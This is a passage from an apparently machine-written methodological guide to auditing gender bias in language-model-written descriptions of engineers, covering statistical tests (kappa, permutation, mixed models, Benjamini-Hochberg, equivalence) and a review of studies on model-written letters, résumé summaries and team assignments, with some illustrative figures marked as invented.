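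Now suppose hedges are rare. Out of 100 descriptions, both coders answer yes for 2 and no for 88, and each coder alone answers yes for another 5. They agree on 90 per cent, which sounds better, but kappa is only 0.23. They agree on just 2 of the 12 descriptions in which at least one of them sees a hedge.

This is why a bare percentage is hard to interpret. For example, *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of online posts about AI companions, reports 87 per cent agreement between a person and three model coders, though the study deliberately made the test harder by including extra posts on which the models had disagreed.

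A badly chosen sample can make any measure useless. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026), a model decided whether each item counted as gossip-like talk. All 60 items in the sample were ones it had accepted, so the sample could not show whether the model was right to accept them. Two people who judged the items afresh agreed on only half of them. An auditor checking for hedges should therefore include plenty of descriptions that the model marked as hedged and plenty that it did not. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 examples of a hedge that occurs in one description in twenty.

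No single kappa threshold suits every question, because people disagree more about some questions than others. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) labelled 17,930 turns of conversation using a sensible rule, fixed before any scores were seen. A model was used for a question only if its agreement with the human answers came within 0.05 of the agreement between two people. Two models qualified and labelled everything, and on the questions both could code, their kappas with each other ranged from 0.64 to 0.89.

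Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models may share the same mistakes. In *The human-authorship halo*, model coders agreed with one another somewhat more than people did on whether a comment concerned the voice of a text (0.48 against 0.34) or its novelty (0.47 against 0.27). But the models also marked voice in many comments where the two people had not both marked it. The cause and purpose columns of the coding sheet require similar interpretation, so they will probably be less reliable than the position column, which requires little more than counting.

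The human labels can also change. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which studied how sixty models behave when a user pushes back, tested six model coders. Four passed its test when compared with people's original labels, but none passed on its own after the author ruled on the disagreements and corrected the labels. The author also asked three other models to predict which of 17 codes two readers would agree on. Their predictions correlated only weakly with the readers' actual agreement (0.28), which could be chance. A model therefore can't be relied on to predict which columns of a coding sheet are trustworthy, so at least two people have to code the same texts to find out.

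### Peter and Helen under each method

The descriptions of Peter and Helen are equally positive and equally true, which makes them a useful test of what each method would miss.

| Method | Result for the pair | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tone score | Both positive | Everything that differs |
| Agentic and communal word lists | No agentic words in either; one communal word for Helen if "helped" counts as "help" | Order, omissions and the colleague's share of the credit |
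| Log-odds | Needs many texts; "analysis" might then lean towards men and "helped" towards women | Order, and which skill the hedge weakens |
| Sentence classifier | Probably agentic for Peter; 0 or −100 for Helen, depending on one mixed sentence | Which skill the text credits, and why |
| Entailment, description against profile | No unsupported claims in either | Omissions, order and hedges |
| Entailment, profile against description | Analysis missing for Helen, guide missing for Peter | Order, hedges and purpose |
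| Coding sheet | Differences in every column | Anything the codebook does not mention |

Helen's score from the sentence classifier varies so widely because her description has only two sentences. The first, about training graduates, is probably communal, and the second mentions both an achievement and a colleague's help. Sentence-level scores are unstable for short descriptions, so the auditor has to average over many descriptions.

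The masked coding sheet should be the main measure of skill anchoring, since it is the only method here that records it. Entailment checks can confirm the sheet's column for absent skills and add a count of invented ones. Log-odds are most useful for finding what the codebook overlooked. If "meticulous" is far more common under women's names, the auditor has a new hypothesis but needs fresh descriptions to test it, because among thousands of words some will differ sharply by chance.

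## Testing whether a difference comes from the name

Even if a model ignores gender completely, the average scores for men's and women's names will almost never be equal, because the model words its texts differently each time and any list of names includes a few unusual ones. The auditor has to work out how large a gap these two sources of variation could produce by themselves.

### Subtracting inside each matched group

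Taking the difference between names within each matched group (one profile and one prompt) before averaging matters because descriptions usually vary far more between profiles than between names. Suppose descriptions of an engineer known for stress analysis open with a technical skill 93 per cent of the time under men's names and 87 per cent under women's. For an engineer known for client work, the figures are 23 and 17 per cent. The gap between names is 6 points within each profile, but the 70-point difference between profiles would obscure it if the auditor pooled all the texts. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) compares this approach to a repeated-measures design, in which every subject receives every treatment. Such designs have more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real effect.

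Matching also keeps differences between applications from being mistaken for an effect of the name. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models judge applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. In a side test with reworded instructions, their schedule accidentally paired Black names with weaker job applications. Those applications averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names. One reworded prompt therefore seemed to penalise Black names by 0.32, but the penalty shrank to 0.01 when they compared matched applications.

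Missing texts can unbalance a group too. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models whether to invest in start-ups whose founders had different names and universities. Of about 248,000 responses, 251 broke the required format. In one run these failures clustered among certain kinds of founder, so discarding them would have biased the result. Facchini instead used a fixed rule to recover the answers. An auditor of descriptions needs a similar rule for refusals and overlong texts, and should report how many occurred under each gender's names.

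### Shuffling the name labels

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. If the name has no effect, the labels "man" and "woman" inside a matched group are interchangeable, so a program can shuffle them, recalculate the average gap, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues used 1,000 such shuffles on model-written résumé summaries in *Bias in the Tails* (2026).

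The p-value for a very small audit can be worked out by hand. Suppose five profiles each have one description under a man's name and one under a woman's, and the man's text has more technical detail in all five. Swapping or not swapping the labels in each profile gives 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. Only two produce a lead this large: the real arrangement, where men lead, and the one with every label swapped, where women do. The p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 5 per cent level even though all five profiles show the same difference. A sixth profile with the same result would give 2 ÷ 64, or 0.031.

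Audits with varied profiles have to shuffle the name labels within each profile. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) shuffles identity labels across its whole population, which suits its question of whether one group's acceptance rate differs from the overall rate. In an audit with varied profiles, shuffling across all of them would bring the 70-point difference between the stress analyst and the client specialist back into the comparison. The shuffled gaps would then vary so much that a real gap of 6 points would not stand out.

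Shuffling gender labels one description at a time tests whether names matter at all, so it can mistake the effect of a single name for an effect of gender. Suppose the model describes every Emily as unusually warm for some reason unrelated to gender. In the real data, all the Emily descriptions count towards the women's average, but shuffling spreads them across both genders and their effect cancels out, so the real gap looks rarer than it should. To test for gender, the auditor should relabel whole names, giving each name the same new label in every profile. With 20 matched pairs of names, swapping labels within pairs allows 2²⁰ arrangements, just over a million.

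### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much descriptions differ when the auditor simply runs the same name and prompt again. One way to measure it is Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of words in two texts:

J(A, B) = number of different words in both texts ÷ number of different words in either text

For example, "redesigned the pump housing and cut vibration" and "redesigned the housing and cut pump noise" share six of their eight distinct words, so J is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. J is 1 when two texts use the same set of words and 0 when they share none.

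Nghiem and colleagues compared the average similarity between texts for different names with the average similarity between reruns for one name:

gap = average J across names − average J across reruns of the same name

A gap of zero means changing the name alters the wording no more than rerunning the prompt does. A negative gap means the name has an additional effect.

For gender, this comparison is more useful if it uses the masked texts and adds a baseline comparing different names of the same gender. Without masking, "he" and "she" alone would lower the similarity between men's and women's texts. Seshadri and colleagues used this kind of baseline when testing how models rank résumés, replacing one white woman's name with another of similar frequency. The sample design's two descriptions for each of 40 names give the following pairs. The similarities are invented.

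| Pair of descriptions | Pairs in one matched group | Average J |
|---|---|---|
| Same name, run twice | 40 | 0.62 |
| Different names, same gender | 1,520 | 0.60 |
| Different genders | 1,600 | 0.57 |

Here, changing the name lowers the similarity by 0.02, and changing the gender as well lowers it by a further 0.03. If changing the gender had no additional effect, the model would be reacting to names but not to gender.

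Jaccard similarity ignores word order, so two texts with the same sentences in opposite orders would score 1. It is also symmetric, so it can't show which engineer gets the technical opening. The auditor can apply the same comparison to the coded outcomes, but the difference between any two texts is weak evidence. Suppose descriptions open with a technical skill 58 per cent of the time under men's names and 52 per cent under women's. Two texts for the same gender will differ on this about 49.3 per cent of the time, and a man's and a woman's text will differ 49.7 per cent of the time. Comparing texts in pairs therefore barely shows the 6-point gap, which becomes clear only in averages over many texts.

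### Names as a random sample

Consider an invented audit with 40 profiles and ten names per gender, where the outcome is whether the first skill credited is technical. On average, men's names lead by 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The size of the lead varies from profile to profile, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error, which measures how far the average lead would typically stray by chance, is:

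standard error = 0.15 ÷ √40 = 0.024

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.014 to 0.106. The interval excludes zero, so the auditor would report a significant lead for men.

This calculation allows for the choice of profiles but not for the choice of names. Every profile uses the same 20 names. If the men's list includes a name that the model associates with a famous inventor, the men's lead rises in all 40 profiles, and the variation between profiles does not reveal the problem.

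Now treat the ten names per gender as a sample from all the names the auditor might have drawn. Suppose that names of the same gender differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.05, after allowing for run-to-run noise. The uncertainty about the men's names and the women's names then adds two terms:

standard error = √(0.15² ÷ 40 + 0.05² ÷ 10 + 0.05² ÷ 10) = 0.033

The interval becomes −0.004 to 0.124, which includes zero. Both intervals come from the same texts, but the narrower one applies only to these 20 names, whereas the wider one applies to men's and women's names in general. Since the question is about gender, the wider interval is the one to report. More names would narrow it:

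| Names per gender | Standard error | 95 per cent interval | Smallest lead that could ever be significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | −0.004 to 0.124 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 0.029 | 0.004 to 0.116 | 0.031 |
| 40 | 0.026 | 0.009 to 0.111 | 0.022 |

The last column assumes unlimited profiles and unlimited reruns, leaving the names as the only source of uncertainty. It shows why more reruns cannot replace more names. Reruns make each name's average steadier but do nothing to the two terms for the choice of names. With ten names per gender, a lead of 0.04 would stay inconclusive even after a million descriptions. (All these intervals are slightly too narrow, because small samples call for a multiplier a little above 1.96.)

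Psychologists have known of this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark pointed out that researchers were testing people on a handful of words and drawing conclusions about language in general, although their statistics allowed only for differences between people. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, tests that ignore one source of variation could produce false alarms at ten times the intended rate or more. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) showed that the same mistake was widespread in research on attitudes, where the materials are often photographs of faces. They recommend a mixed model, a regression that estimates the average effect along with how much results vary between people and between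 materials. In an audit of engineers, the model would separately estimate the variation between profiles, names and reruns.

Counting reruns as independent evidence is a related mistake, and it is easy to make when a model can answer thousands of times. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that this inflates the sample size and makes intervals too narrow. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports having treated three reruns of eight cases as 24 independent observations, and its main result did not hold after the correction.

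Facchini's investment study shows how much the choice of unit of analysis can matter. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered more money to founders with French names than to founders with white American names (d = 0.30). A year later the preference was gone. The change had a p-value below 0.001 when each of the 5,400 responses per year counted as a separate observation. The p-value was 0.131 when each name counted as one observation, with only six names in each group. Both p-values are corrected for the number of tests.

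Names do not always vary this much. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 full names, and the standard deviation between names was only 0.004 on the scale of Cohen's d. Removing any one name changed no main result by more than 0.02, so treating the names as fixed would have made little difference. Gaebler and colleagues' intervals for teaching applications allow for variation between applications but not between names. This probably makes little difference either, because they used 80 names per gender.

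An audit with one name per gender can't estimate how much results vary between names of the same gender. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 letters for "Hannah" with 30 for "Eric", so more letters for those two names would not have separated the effect of gender from the effect of the names.

### Many comparisons

At the 5 per cent level, a test has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm when nothing differs. Testing 28 word categories therefore yields 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76 per cent. An audit of engineers that tests the six forms of skill anchoring for technical and collaborative skills in four branches of engineering runs 48 tests, which would produce an average of 2.4 false alarms if nothing differed.

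The usual remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results that an auditor reports as real. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with a threshold:

threshold = 0.05 × k ÷ m

The auditor then finds the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold and accepts that result and every result before it.

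Mao and colleagues tested 28 word categories without such a correction. Two of these, which count gendered words such as "his" and "her", served as controls. Of the other 26, three were significant at the 5 per cent level: personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs such as "can", and words about communication. All three had higher rates for Hannah. The table compares their p-values with the thresholds and includes an invented set of results for contrast.

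| Position k | Threshold (m = 26) | Mao and colleagues | Invented results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0019 | 0.005 (pronouns) | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0038 | 0.045 (auxiliary verbs) | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.047 (communication) | 0.005 |

None of the three real results passes, but all three invented ones do. A p-value of 0.005 fails when it is the smallest of 26 but passes when it is the third smallest, because several strong results together are less likely to be due to chance.

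A second test by Mao and colleagues supports the stricter reading. They repeated the 30 pairs with the neutral name "Alex", changing only the pronouns. None of the three differences recurred (all p ≈ 0.9). A new difference appeared in words about helping others (p = 0.003), but it would also fail the correction, and its p-value for Hannah and Eric had been 0.917. Chance findings typically appear in one test and not in another, as these did. However, with only 30 pairs, the study had enough power to detect only effects of about d = 0.53 or larger, so it could easily have missed smaller real ones.

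Kaplan and colleagues also tested 28 word lists, but they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They preferred it to the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests and so misses more real differences. An auditor can instead name one primary outcome in advance, such as whether the first skill is technical, test it at the full 5 per cent level without correction, and treat everything else as secondary.

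### Differences too small to matter

A very large sample creates the opposite problem, because it can make any non-zero gap statistically significant. Suppose about half of all descriptions open with a technical skill, and the true gap between men's and women's names is half a percentage point. With roughly 77,000 independent descriptions per gender, that gap would be significant at the 5 per cent level, although no reader would notice it. Nghiem and colleagues studied nearly a million summaries and found significant length differences of less than one word.

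A count of significant tests is also flawed, because it depends on sample size. Seshadri and colleagues tested whether four demographic groups were equally common among the résumés that models ranked highest. The shares were significantly uneven for 3.66 per cent of job advertisements on average. When they combined the advertisements for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.68 per cent. They attribute the rise mainly to the larger samples, not to a change in how the models treated the groups.

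A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the name makes no difference, because the audit may only have been too small to detect one. To support a finding of no meaningful difference, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which starts from the smallest gap that would matter, called the margin. One one-sided test then checks whether the data rule out a gap beyond the margin in men's favour, and a second does the same for women. Both tests succeed at the 5 per cent level exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. Four invented results show what can happen with a margin of 0.05, or five percentage points.

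| Estimated lead | Standard error | 95 per cent interval | 90 per cent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | −0.029 to 0.049 | −0.023 to 0.043 | No difference large enough to matter |
| 0.01 | 0.033 | −0.055 to 0.075 | −0.044 to 0.064 | Undecided |
| 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.004 to 0.036 | 0.007 to 0.033 | A real difference, too small to matter |
| 0.06 | 0.026 | 0.009 to 0.111 | 0.017 to 0.103 | A real difference, possibly too small to matter |

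The last row shows the audit with 40 names per gender. Even that larger audit establishes only that men's names have some lead, because a true lead of 0.03 would also fit the data.

Vohra and Ravikiran based their equivalence margins on the differences between ethnic groups in an earlier benchmark. When models rated job applications one at a time, Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points over white names. The 95 per cent interval just excluded zero, but the result was not significant after correction for 36 tests. The equivalence test showed that any advantage was below 0.084, within the margin of 0.090. When models ranked applicants side by side, the first sample could rule out only penalties above 0.174 positions, far outside the margin of 0.067. A larger sample lowered this limit to 0.052, within the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to collect the larger sample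 after seeing the first result, which somewhat weakens the evidence from it.

Testing against a margin taken from an earlier study shows whether an effect of that size has recurred, but not whether smaller effects are harmless, since that depends on how readers respond to the text.

A finding of no difference is more convincing if the auditor has shown that the method can detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their data and checked whether the analysis recovered them. It recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 and 0.19 of a planted 0.25, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. For engineers, the auditor could take descriptions written without a name, label them "man" or "woman" at random, and move a technical skill to the front in enough of the "man" texts to create a 10-point lead. If the coding and analysis do not then find a lead of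 roughly 10 points, their results for the real names are weak evidence.

### Equal averages, unequal spread

Two groups can have the same average and still receive different treatment. Suppose every description of Peter contains three concrete details about his technical work, while half of Helen's contain five and half contain one. The average is three for both, so comparing averages would show no difference. But if a recruiter wants at least three details before arranging an interview, Peter always passes and Helen passes half the time.

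Kaplan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's letters varied more for women's names than for men's in several categories of language. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes JobFair, a benchmark that reports hiring bias as two separate measures, a shift in level and a change in spread. An auditor can test spread with the same permutation procedure by recording the difference in standard deviations, rather than averages, after each shuffle.

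Large differences also need a noise floor, because some reruns with the same name will differ greatly by chance. Nghiem and colleagues took the difference that only 5 per cent of same-name reruns exceeded, then counted how often changing the name produced a larger one. If 8 per cent of name changes exceeded that threshold, large differences would be 1.6 times as common as under reruns alone. This can happen even if neither gender does better on average. The harm is then arbitrary treatment, because an engineer's description depends partly on a name that should be irrelevant.

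For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the first skill is technical, the average determines the spread within a group, so the auditor should compare the gaps for each profile instead.

### What to fix in advance and what to report

Generating another thousand descriptions costs little, so an auditor who dislikes the first result can easily try another prompt, another word list or another subgroup. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends publishing a plan first. The plan should define which tests belong to the family that the correction covers, and should base the sample size on the number of independent clusters instead of the raw number of responses. For an audit of engineers, the plan would also contain:

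- the primary outcome and the smallest gap that matters
- the names, profiles and prompts, and how the auditor chose them
- the codebook and the rule for failed texts
- the number of runs, the temperature and the date on which data collection will stop

Auditors can depart from their plan if they report the change. Kaplan and colleagues list two departures from theirs, including dropping the tone score. *We Fixed the Scorer First* gives the original and corrected p-values side by side, because reporting only the corrected ones would look like choosing a method for the result it gave.

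The report should give the estimated gap and its interval for every planned outcome, including those with null results, and the separate gaps for each profile and name. It should also give the exact model version and the dates of the requests. Of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available by the same route a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts under the same dated identifier and found that its overall pattern of preferences had changed significantly (p = 0.005), although no change in a single preference remained significant after correction at the level of names. The preference for women founders was among the more stable, at d = 0.18 in the first year and 0.22 in the second.

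An auditor may request one model and get a response from another. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Many services return the model version with each response, and the auditor should store it every time. Facchini did not store it in 2025, and so cannot tell whether the provider changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or served a different model under that name.

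## What audits of model-written letters, summaries and profiles have found

The size of the gender gap in these audits depends largely on how much the auditor tells the model about the person. Models have often written differently about men and women when given little more than a name. When given a full record, they have mostly picked the same facts and used the same tone for both, with small differences in how they judged the applicant. The few studies of engineers mostly measured how models choose between people, not how they describe them.

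### Letters and résumés written from almost nothing

In 2023, Wan and colleagues tested models with and without detailed information. In the test without it, they asked ChatGPT to write a recommendation letter from a person's name, age, gender and occupation. Letters about women focused more on warmth and personality, and letters about men more on professional standing. Because the prompt stated the person's gender, the test measured the effect of that label as much as the effect of the name.

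In a stronger test in 2024, Kaplan and colleagues preregistered their predictions and collected 1,400 ChatGPT letters for 200 names, using several short prompts. As predicted, with most prompts the letters for women's names had more words about other people and more communal or doubt-raising language. Some prompts produced more achievement and agentic language for men and others more for women, so an auditor who tried only one prompt could have reported a clear bias in either direction. Women's letters also tended to score higher on "clout", perhaps because they had more words about other people.

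Wan and Chang's benchmark, LABE, found a more consistent pattern in the same period. Model-written texts about women tended to have fewer agentic sentences than texts about men, and texts about Black women had especially few.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, looked at the facts a model invents as well as its style. When ChatGPT generated résumés, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. This difference could matter more to an engineer than a few warm adjectives, since employers often require a minimum number of years of experience.

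These findings are about models from 2023 and 2024, and later evidence on letters is weaker. For example, the small 2026 comparison of letters for Hannah and Eric found no reliable difference. The older results are still a good reason to include a bare request such as "Describe Emily, an engineer" in an audit.

### Summaries of a fixed record

For their second test, Wan and colleagues had two early models, ChatGPT and the open model Alpaca, write letters from biographies. They swapped the names and gendered words in the biographies, so each letter about a man had a counterpart about a woman with the same career. The men's letters were still more agentic on average.

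Later studies of résumé summaries found much less. Seshadri and colleagues had six models summarise 525 model-written résumés and 1,175 from a public collection. They used 100 first names for each of four groups (Black and white women and men) and gave everyone the surname Williams. Some versions also listed clubs, awards and volunteering that suggested the applicant's gender or ethnicity. They compared the summaries on reading ease, reading time, positive tone, subjectivity and regard, which is how favourably a text portrays someone, and calculated the share of statistical tests that showed a significant difference. That share was at or near zero for gender in the main results and at most 3 per cent overall, but it reached 20 per cent for ethnicity.

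In a separate task, human-resources staff compared summaries, and their preferences supported using these measures as signs of how a recruiter would react. But none of the measures records which skills a summary includes or who gets the credit for them. The invented paragraphs about Peter and Helen would probably pass all five. The result is good evidence that models no longer praise men and women in noticeably different tones, but it provides little evidence about skill anchoring.

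Nghiem and colleagues came closer to measuring skills. They built 1,073 résumés from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists typical tasks for each job. Each job on a résumé had one analytical, one managerial, one technical or operational, and one social task. The researchers paired the résumés with real job advertisements and varied only the applicant's name, using 320 first names from eight groups (men and women who were Asian, Black, Hispanic or white). Four models wrote 982,656 summaries, and 928,568 remained after the researchers removed those in the wrong format and any incomplete sets of eight.

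Each summary had four sentences. The first three could contain only facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how the applicant suited the job. The prompt told the models to refer to everyone neutrally, for example as "they", and no summary contained a gendered pronoun. The results therefore reflect an instruction that few people give when they ask for a staff biography.

One of the less prominent results bears most directly on engineers' skills, because no other audit described here comes as close to measuring which skills the models select and in what order. A classifier labelled each factual sentence by the type of task it described, which would have shown if the models opened with technical work for men and social work for women. The share of any task type in any of the three positions differed by at most 1.5 percentage points between groups, and by less than 1 point in three of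 the four models.

The classifier labelled about 85 per cent of ordinary test sentences correctly, and 71 per cent of a small set of harder ones. These errors are unlikely to have hidden a large gap. The broad categories are a more serious limitation, because a summary could replace an impressive technical task with a routine one and keep the same label.

The facts were stable too. A checking program rated most factual sentences as supported by the résumé, regardless of the name. One of the researchers reread 50 sentences that the program had doubted and found invented facts in only three.

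### Large shifts in the evaluative sentence

The fourth sentence varied more. Nghiem and colleagues scored it for agency with a publicly available classifier, and counted a shift as large if it exceeded 95 per cent of the differences between same-name reruns. In three of the four models, changing the name caused large shifts more often than rerunning the prompt did. For one chief executive applicant, Llama's sentence included "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under a Black man's. The classifier scored these sentences 0.08 and 0.90 out of 1 for agency.

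The researchers chose that example for its size, so it should not be taken as typical. Large shifts favoured women about as often as they favoured men. Averaging the published figures for the eight groups by gender gives a slight tilt towards more agentic wording for women in three models and for men in the fourth. All these averages are within 0.02 of zero, on a scale where 1 would mean that every large shift favoured the same group. Ethnicity seemed to matter more than gender. In the three models with excess shifts, none of the ten most affected pairs of groups paired men and women of the same ethnicity. But men and women of the same ethnicity shared a surname, so changing the ethnicity replaced both the first name and the surname, while changing the gender replaced only the first name.

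Nghiem and colleagues conclude that names make a model's judgement of an applicant unstable without consistently favouring any group. Their figures suggest that repeated outputs are a simpler explanation for part of this result. They ran the models at temperature zero, which makes a model pick the most likely next word each time, so reruns often produced the same sentence.

| Model | Same-name reruns with identical agency scores | Large shifts after a name change, relative to reruns |
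|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.6% | 1.60 to 1.77 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 1.39 to 1.52 times |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.4% | 1.29 to 1.40 times |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6% | 1.01 to 1.04 times |

The ranges in the last column cover the eight groups. Name changes seemed to have more effect on the output of models that more often gave the same output when rerun. One would expect this if any small edit to the input, even an irrelevant one, can tip a close choice between two words. Rerunning an unchanged prompt at temperature zero produces unusually little variation, and the extra variation seen after a name change might be smaller at the settings most people use. A better comparison would replace a name with another of the same gender and ethnicity, but each set of eight summaries had only one name per group.

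Between 72 and 88 per cent of the cases with a large shift after a name change also had a large shift between reruns, so most of these cases involved judgements that were already unstable.

### The hiring simulation

Nghiem and colleagues then tested whether these differences could affect hiring. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, scored applicants from 1 to 10 for competence, agency and overall fit. They based each score on either the original résumé, only the evaluative sentence, or the whole summary. Each condition covered 5,000 sets of eight versions. The table shows the results for fit when Gemma had written the summaries, with GPT-4o-mini's judgements first and Gemma's second.

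| What the judge read | Average gap between highest and lowest score | Sets with a gap of 2 points or more | Pairs in which only one version scored 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 0.53 / 0.35 | 5.4% / 8.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 0.74 / 0.71 | 14.0% / 20.6% | 8.8% / 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 0.47 / 0.42 | 5.9% / 8.3% | 4.4% / 4.4% |

Scores were much less stable when the judge read only the evaluative sentence. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 6, with Gemma as the judge, about one pair in ten would produce different outcomes for the same applicant. Few recruiters would decide on a single sentence, however. With the whole summary, scores were about as stable as with the résumé, except in the tenth of cases where the evaluative sentence varied most in agency. Of those cases, 15.2 per cent had a gap of at least 2 points when GPT-4o-mini read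 the whole summary, compared with 7.2 per cent when it read the résumé.

The gender gap was small and favoured women. GPT-4o-mini scored women's résumés between 0.02 and 0.08 points higher than those of men of the same ethnicity. When it read the evaluative sentence or the whole summary instead, no gap exceeded 0.02 points. The gaps may have been smaller because the résumés had names on them, whereas the researchers had discarded any summary that revealed the name, leaving only the wording to indicate gender. The simulation therefore supports summarising without names and pronouns more than summarising in general. It also had no human recruiters, who might react differently to the same sentence.

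### A German word that reveals gender

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, tested an intermediate case, in which models had many facts but also had to invent some. The 30 anonymous questionnaires they used, from a German job-matching company, recorded skills, education and preferences, but no employers or dates. They combined each questionnaire with 40 German or Turkish names and asked models to write a full résumé, filling any gaps realistically. They then removed the names and contact details, made gendered job titles neutral, and trained a simple program to guess the gender of the original name from the remaining words.

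The program guessed gender correctly for 83 per cent of ChatGPT's résumés, 88 per cent of Gemini's and 67 per cent of those from a mid-sized Qwen model, where chance was 50 per cent. Yet counts of agentic and communal words showed no consistent gap between men and women. The most reliable clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker or specialist, which was more common in the women's résumés. For men, ChatGPT more often used "Fachmann" and Gemini "Profi". The program's guesses about ethnicity were close to chance.

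Leininger and colleagues correctly stress that these words are formally neutral or had been made neutral, but the difference mostly reflects how German nouns work, and English has few equivalents. Their clean-up merged "Fachmann" with its female form, "Fachfrau", but treated "Fachkraft" as a separate word. A model that uses "Fachmann" for men and "Fachkraft" for women, because "Fachfrau" is rarer, reveals the person's gender without describing the woman as less skilled. The mid-sized Qwen model also used "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented) more often for men, which looks more like a stereotype.

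Two descriptions can let a reader guess each person's gender without making either person look worse. The difference in wording could still cause harm if a company trained a screening program on past decisions that favoured men, because the program could learn to penalise the word "Fachkraft".

### Stories and selections of engineers

Three studies include engineers, but none compares how a model credits the same engineer's skills under a man's and a woman's name.

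In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models play workers in India. For example, they might tell a model that it was a female engineer with a manipulative personality and ask for a project blueprint that reflected her thoughts and feelings. The 23,400 texts covered 50 occupations, so engineers account for 468 of them. The researchers measured whether each text's most stereotyped sentence was closer in meaning to a set of male-stereotyped sentences or to a set of female-stereotyped ones.

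Across all 50 occupations, stating the worker's gender moved the texts towards the stereotype of that gender. Several personality descriptions had a larger effect than gender. For example, describing the worker as manipulative or callous made the text more stereotypically male for both men and women. An auditor should therefore keep personality descriptions out of the prompt or hold them constant.

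The scores are hard to interpret for engineers. The list of male-stereotyped words includes "engineer", so a text about engineering may score as masculine whoever wrote it. Hindi verbs and adjectives change with gender, so grammar may explain part of the gap in Hindi. The prompts also stated the gender and asked the model to speak as the engineer, which is a different task from describing a colleague.

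Bano, Gunatilake and Hoda (2025), in *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?*, came close to running a matched-name audit of how models describe engineers. They had GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot each write 50 profiles of software professionals, then made a version of every profile with the opposite gender and another with no name or gendered pronouns. Both models wrote a recommendation for each profile and chose the five best candidates for each of four jobs. This gave the researchers recommendations for the same engineer as a man and as a woman, but they mainly analyzed whom the models selected and whether the reasons were sound, rather than how the paired recommendations described each skill.

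The main conclusion, that both models preferred men, rests on little data. In the gendered version, men took 12 of GPT-4's 20 shortlist places and 13 of Copilot's. If each place were an independent coin toss, a split at least as uneven as GPT-4's would occur about half the time. When the profiles had no gender, 13 of GPT-4's 20 choices had originally been women and 15 of Copilot's had originally been men, so the most uneven split came from profiles without names or pronouns. Copilot also chose the first person on its shortlist as the best candidate every time, which is a reason to randomise the order.

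The study is more useful as evidence that GPT-4 invented skills for candidates. It justified choosing one man, Ethan Brown, partly by citing strategic problem-solving and communication skills that his profile did not mention. It also credited several other shortlisted candidates with skills their profiles did not support.

Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, provide the clearest evidence of a gender effect in an engineering task, although they measured decisions rather than written descriptions. They asked three models to divide classes of 28 students among four software teams: core development, interface design, databases and quality assurance. The 140 names came from seven countries, with ten men's and ten women's names from each. In the most detailed version, each student had a list of skills that suited two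 of the teams.

The models chose one of the two teams that suited the student's skills 99.2 per cent of the time, but gender influenced which one. When a student suited both core development and interface design, the odds of being assigned to core development were 2.53 times as high for men as for women with GPT-4.1, 2.81 times with GPT-5.2 and 1.43 times with DeepSeek V3.2. If a woman had a 50 per cent chance of joining core development, an equally qualified man's chance would be 72, 74 and 59 per cent respectively.

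Both teams suited the student, so no single assignment would look wrong. But the models sent more women to interface design, which they seemed to treat as the team for beginners. When given each student's year, they tended to put first-year students in interface design and final-year students in core development.

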